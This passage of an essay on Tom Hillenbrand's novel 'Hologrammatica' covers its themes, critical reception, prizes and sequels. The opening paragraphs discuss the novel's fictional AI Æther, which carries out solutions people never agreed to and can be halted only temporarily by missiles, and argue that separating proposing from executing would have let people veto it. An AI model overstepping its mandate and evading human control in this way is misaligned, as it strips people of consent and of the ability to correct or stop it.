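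But nobody had agreed to those results. People asked for a solution, got a proposal they found hard to accept, and then had something else done to them. They could stop Æther only with missiles, and even then only temporarily. Fran thinks the calls for a safe AI are nonsense. She can't understand why Turing II, which she sees as a warning, has made so many people want an AI again. UNANPAI's sociologists think it reminded people that building one is possible. No one in these chapters explains how to check that a new AI is safe before switching it on.

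The publisher's question also combines two powers that people could have kept separate. Æther could both find solutions and carry them out. If it had only been able to propose them, people could have rejected the uncomfortable one, unless Æther was clever enough to persuade them to accept it.

Fran's opinion is not necessarily Hillenbrand's. He has her work for an agency whose budget rose enormously after the second incident, and other characters point out how convenient this was. His short author profile on Goodreads lists artificial intelligence, holograms and climate change as the series' subjects, which doesn't show which side he takes.

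### Two kinds of mind in a cube

The law treats Perrotte and Æther very differently, although both are programs running on quantum computers. Soldiers blow Æther up, while Perrotte keeps her name, her job and her flat. Doyle is buying coffee for his producer a few days after he becomes a program.

The narrator of *Qube* says the Turing incident is named after Alan Turing, who considered when people must regard a computer as an intelligent being equal to themselves. Turing's 1950 paper made a more modest proposal, a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Doyle would do well at this, and so presumably would Æther, if it hid how fast it could calculate. But that wouldn't help Æther, because UNANPAI cares where a mind comes from and what it can do.

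Fran says that a quant "thinks and feels no differently" from anybody else. Clifford Torus, a rich and ruthless man seeking immortality in *Qube*, similarly complains that digitizing your mind makes you neither cleverer nor faster. A quant is therefore no more dangerous than the person was before the operation. A cogit also needs a body, so nobody can run a thousand copies of Perrotte in a data centre. Æther didn't need one. Hillenbrand's characters can't explain why a human mind needs a body and a machine mind doesn't, but the difference makes it much easier to allow digitized human minds and ban machine minds.

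The distinction between a digitized person and an AI might not last. If somebody solves the Descartes conundrum, a cogit may be able to run on a bare computer, where its owner could copy it freely and perhaps speed it up. UNANPAI would then have to decide whether it was a person or a forbidden AI. Its officers couldn't be impartial, since Fran and the head of the London office are both quants. Fran's badge shows a brain that is half organic and half computer chip.

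Doyle asks in his film whether it was right to destroy Æther, which was "in a way" an intelligent form of life. Fran doesn't hear an answer, because Doyle himself walks into the lobby and she has to switch the film off.

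## How did critics, prize juries and readers receive the novel?

*Hologrammatica* was a bestseller, as Henderson notes, and both crime and science fiction juries honoured it. Readers mostly liked it too. Of the 1,549 who rated it on Goodreads, 85 percent gave it four or five stars and about 3 percent gave it one or two. The press quotations in the book's advertising are naturally favourable, so the more detailed objections come from readers and Henderson.

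### Prizes from two genres

Hillenbrand's publisher reports that the novel won the Radio Bremen Crime Prize for 2018 and the German Science Fiction Prize for 2019. The publisher also lists a place on the 2019 shortlist of the Seraph, an award for German fantasy and science fiction, and fourth place on a list of the best crime novels of April 2018. According to Henderson, Hillenbrand's earlier novel *Drohnenland* also won prizes in both genres, the Glauser Prize for the best German crime novel and the Kurd Laßwitz Prize for the best German science fiction novel.

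A committee awards the German Science Fiction Prize, which is worth 1,000 euros. In 2019 the committee nominated twelve novels, all first printed in German the year before, according to *Nominierungen für den Deutschen Science-Fiction-Preis 2019* (2019) in the newsletter Der phantastische Bücherbrief. One of the other nominees was Andreas Eschbach's *NSA*, in which Nazi Germany has computers and mass surveillance. *NSA* had already won that year's Kurd Laßwitz Prize, according to *2019 Kurd Laßwitz Preis Winners* (2019) in the American magazine Locus, so the two prizes for the best German science fiction novel of 2018 went to different novels.

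The April list was one issue of the *Krimibestenliste*, a jury's monthly selection of ten crime novels that appears in a Sunday newspaper and on public radio. The critic Tobias Gohlis founded the list and is its spokesman. In *Was waren die zehn besten Kriminalromane des Jahres 2018*, Gohlis (2018) counted 69 titles on the list that year, so a place on it was a distinction, though not a rare one. Gohlis also praised *Hologrammatica* under his own name, and the advertising uses the same words again as the Sunday newspaper's verdict, so the listing, his praise and the newspaper's verdict are not three independent opinions.

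### Highly philosophical, or philosophy light?

Thomas Lindemann of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* called *Hologrammatica* the most exciting novel of the moment and described a world in which people can hardly perceive reality any more. Barbara Heine of the broadcaster NDR was glad to have science fiction again and thought the book taught people to look more closely. Carola Ebeling of the *taz* called it an unusual story of emancipation. She may have meant Singh, who doesn't want his father's company, but the description could also fit a machine.

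Dana Giesecke was less enthusiastic in the magazine *taz.FUTURZWEI*. She thought readers would be gripped by the novel's world rather than its plot, and that some would find that world sobering.

Critics disagreed most clearly about how deep the book is. Martina Boette-Sonner of Bayern 2 found it "highly philosophical" and called it an event. Gohlis called it "philosophy light", but he meant it kindly, since he also thought Hillenbrand could join the class of Philip K. Dick and J. G. Ballard if he carried on like this.

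Two readers on Goodreads had the same disagreement at greater length. Berengaria, who had loved *Drohnenland*, gave *Hologrammatica* three "wobbly" stars and called it a novel of missed chances. She wanted Hillenbrand to say something about surveillance, about wanting to be somebody else, and about people who reject religion but long for a godlike AI. She thought he gave each of these only a paragraph here and there, and was really hoping to interest Marvel. Nataliya, who gave it five stars, was grateful that he doesn't preach and lets readers draw their own conclusions.

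The opening chapters suggest that Gohlis's phrase is the better description. Singh meets a man who was a woman an hour earlier, wonders briefly what this means, and goes to bed with him. Faucheux covers the connection between mind and body in only two pages. But a narrator who avoids thinking about himself would be unlikely to discuss personal identity at length, and Hillenbrand's short scenes still give readers plenty to argue about.

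### Borrowed ideas

Even admirers say the ideas aren't new. The Goodreads reader reherrma considered the novel the best German science fiction novel of 2018 so far, but listed possible sources for its ideas. The quaestor resembles the hero of Kristine Kathryn Rusch's Miles Flint novels, the uploaded minds recall Richard Morgan's *Altered Carbon*, and *Star Trek* already had intelligent holograms. Reherrma admired how Hillenbrand combines them.

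Other reviewers found the novel less original. Mr. Otherland couldn't understand why anyone would celebrate Hillenbrand as a visionary, since the visions seemed to come from *Minority Report* and *Altered Carbon*. Berengaria thought Hillenbrand had stolen the best things in the book from Philip K. Dick and the British comedy series *Red Dwarf*. Kai Spanke, in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, also noted the borrowing but meant it as a compliment, calling the novel a cyberpunk kaleidoscope full of Hillenbrand's own and other people's ideas.

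The word "stolen" is unfair in at least one case, because Hillenbrand's joke about "Kindred P. Dick" openly admits where the everyman suit comes from. He is harder to defend as a visionary. Ivo, writing on Goodreads in November 2018, thought he had simply picked up the technologies everyone was excited about at the time, but a reader who reviewed the book in January 2026 was impressed by how well he had anticipated them.

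### Too much explanation, or too little

Alexandra, on Goodreads, praised Hillenbrand for avoiding the *Erklärbär* (literally "explaining bear", a German term for someone who explains too much) and letting readers discover the future gradually. Anna Carina complained that the second half had far too much of the *Erklärbär*.

They may both be right. In the German extract offered by the bookseller Lehmanns, the lawyer Mumeishi tells Singh that Cryptocarbon encrypts "uploads". Singh taps his temple and looks at her questioningly, and she nods. A new reader learns only that uploads have something to do with the head. Another reader was slowed down at first because some terms stay unexplained for several hundred pages. CrossingJordan found the glossary at the back helpful, while Nataliya thought attentive readers wouldn't need it. By the second half, Hillenbrand has many mysteries to clear up,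 which requires explanation.

Stephan complained instead that inventions seem to appear without warning whenever the plot needs them. For this reason, he didn't count the book as science fiction, though he enjoyed it as a thriller and rounded his rating up to four stars. The everyman suit fits his complaint, since Singh explains it only when a woman wearing one walks into the flat where he is hiding. The novel prepares readers better for the stripper goggles, which Singh tries on the furniture before he turns to the photograph album.

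Berengaria pointed out that Singh gets into a house in Florida through a cellar window, although houses there rarely have cellars because the ground is unsuitable.

### Singh and the people around him

Singh's voice won over many readers. CrossingJordan took to him at once for his wit, and Nataliya enjoyed his self-mockery. But one reader who liked the plot thought the writing was rather bad. Readers can judge the style from the first page of Hillenbrand's English sample, where, in a John Coltrane piece, "the tenor saxophone sashays around the trumpet like a drunken gigolo". Two sentences later, Singh's own version sounds as if the train's stoker had fallen asleep. The style is that of old American detective novels, slightly overdone, and it continues long after the first page.

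Berengaria called Singh a "Mary Sue", an implausibly perfect character. This seems wrong for a man who plays badly, gets his history mixed up and depends on a drug to get through bad days, although he is remarkably lucky.

Opinions about the other characters differ even more. Alexandra had found the characters in *Drohnenland* flat and thought Hillenbrand had completely fixed this in *Hologrammatica*. Sorrel loved all the characters in the new book. The reader from January 2026 got to know many of them only superficially, and Anna Carina wondered why Hillenbrand put so much effort into Singh's father and then let him fade from the story. On the reading site The StoryGraph, exactly half of those who answered saw strong character development. All the percentages there are close to multiples of an eighth, so perhaps only eight people answered, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

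Hardly anyone objected to the novel's sexual content. One early reviewer thought readers would have to accept the sexual references at the start, but found them neither too frequent nor too detailed and added that the people involved matter to the plot. Another, in August 2026, warned of some "spice". Singh's night with Francesco also serves the plot, because it is how he first sees someone change bodies.

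### Stereotypes in a world of exchangeable bodies

The reviewer Buchwelten praised Hillenbrand for treating his hero's homosexuality as a matter of course and for thinking through so thoroughly what it means to love somebody whose original body may have another sex. Mr. Otherland gave the book an extra star for the courage of choosing a gay main character. But the reader who disliked the prose thought Hillenbrand handled the women and Singh's homosexuality carelessly, and objected to what he or she called constant racist descriptions of people who aren't white. This reader still wanted to know what happens in the sequel.

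Henderson makes a similar criticism in scholarly terms. She places *Hologrammatica* and *Qube* in the tradition of cyberpunk, the branch of science fiction made famous by William Gibson's *Neuromancer*, and finds that they "fail to live up to the full spectrum of their possibilities". Fran, for example, uses a female body to approach another woman because it seems less threatening. Henderson isn't sure whether Hillenbrand is exposing people's prejudices or is influenced by his own. She compares the second possibility to voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which supposedly have no gender but often have a woman's name and a helpful manner.

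Fran's choice at least makes sense in a world where other people still have these prejudices. The catalogue of popular vessels is harder to defend, because Hillenbrand invented both the market and its customers.

Henderson suggests that Hillenbrand needs bodies many readers can picture because he writes thrillers for a mass market. She would also have liked bodies that nobody has imagined yet, but concedes that these would be hard to describe. The dancer with a real monkey's head shows that designers in this world can build stranger bodies, but at the party his head is little more than a costume.

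Henderson is more positive about what the books can do for public debate. She values them as warnings and argues that, because they are popular with people of very different politics, they could start difficult conversations about what kind of society people want. She offers no figures on who reads them, so this is largely a hope. She also borrows the gender theorist Jack Halberstam's suggestion to think of bodies as a series of "stopovers" instead of a home, and finds that it suits Fran, who never seems at home in any body.

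### Five hundred and sixty pages, and then an open ending

Wulf Krueger, who gave the novel three stars, thought Hillenbrand had ruined a good idea by overwriting it. He found the book too long, too complicated and full of tiresome invented words, and complained that Singh and Fran chase false leads while the real action happens elsewhere. Other readers found it a quick read. Stephan finished the first third in half an afternoon, and Rahel thought she could easily have read the whole book in a day.

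The ending divided people more evenly. Henry Lübberstedt, in the magazine *stern*, found it truly surprising, while Krueger found it abrupt and the twists predictable. Dennis was happy to leave some questions unanswered and thought the book worked well on its own. Anna Carina thought there were too many loose threads. CrossingJordan also wanted a longer epilogue, but admitted this was probably because they didn't want to leave the story.

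### Sequels, and a missing translation

Hillenbrand soon published more for such readers. *Crasher*, a short story about the illegal car racers, came out in 2018 as a 99-cent e-book, according to the Author Wars entry *Crasher*. *Qube* followed on 13 February 2020 and, like the first book in the series, has 560 pages. The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* described *Qube* as "Stanislaw Lem on speed", a reference to the Polish science fiction writer. Henderson counts an AI getting into Fran's digitized brain among the book's "not too surprising" twists. She found more to discuss in the final fight, which takes place inside a game, so neither the characters nor the readers can be sure who is real.

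Hillenbrand's *Thanatopia*, published on 13 March 2025, is much shorter, at 384 pages. It came second in the Kurd Laßwitz Prize for the best German novel of its year, with 129 points from 91 voters, according to the prize's *Info ueber Wahlergebnis 2026* (2026). The winner, Nils Westerboer's *Lyneham*, had 204 points, and the third-placed novel was three points behind *Thanatopia*. Reviewers quoted by the Belgian broadcaster BRF called the book philosophical, daring and clever. One of them wrote that the future in Hillenbrand's novels looks like the present on amphetamines; the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* had made nearly the same joke five years earlier.

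Few people outside the German-speaking countries have been able to read *Hologrammatica*. The publisher lists only one foreign sale, of the Russian rights to Gorodets. The only English translation is Whiteside's sample, which covers pages 9 to 40. The lack of a full English edition is a little odd, because *Drohnenland* appeared in English, as *Drone State*, in the same year that *Hologrammatica* came out in German.

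Nataliya, a reader whose only German was "Spätzle" and "Ein Bier, bitte!", read the novel in 2022 with translation software. She copied in the e-book one small paragraph at a time, after her Kindle app had disabled the copy function over suspected piracy. She thought it was "absolutely worth it".
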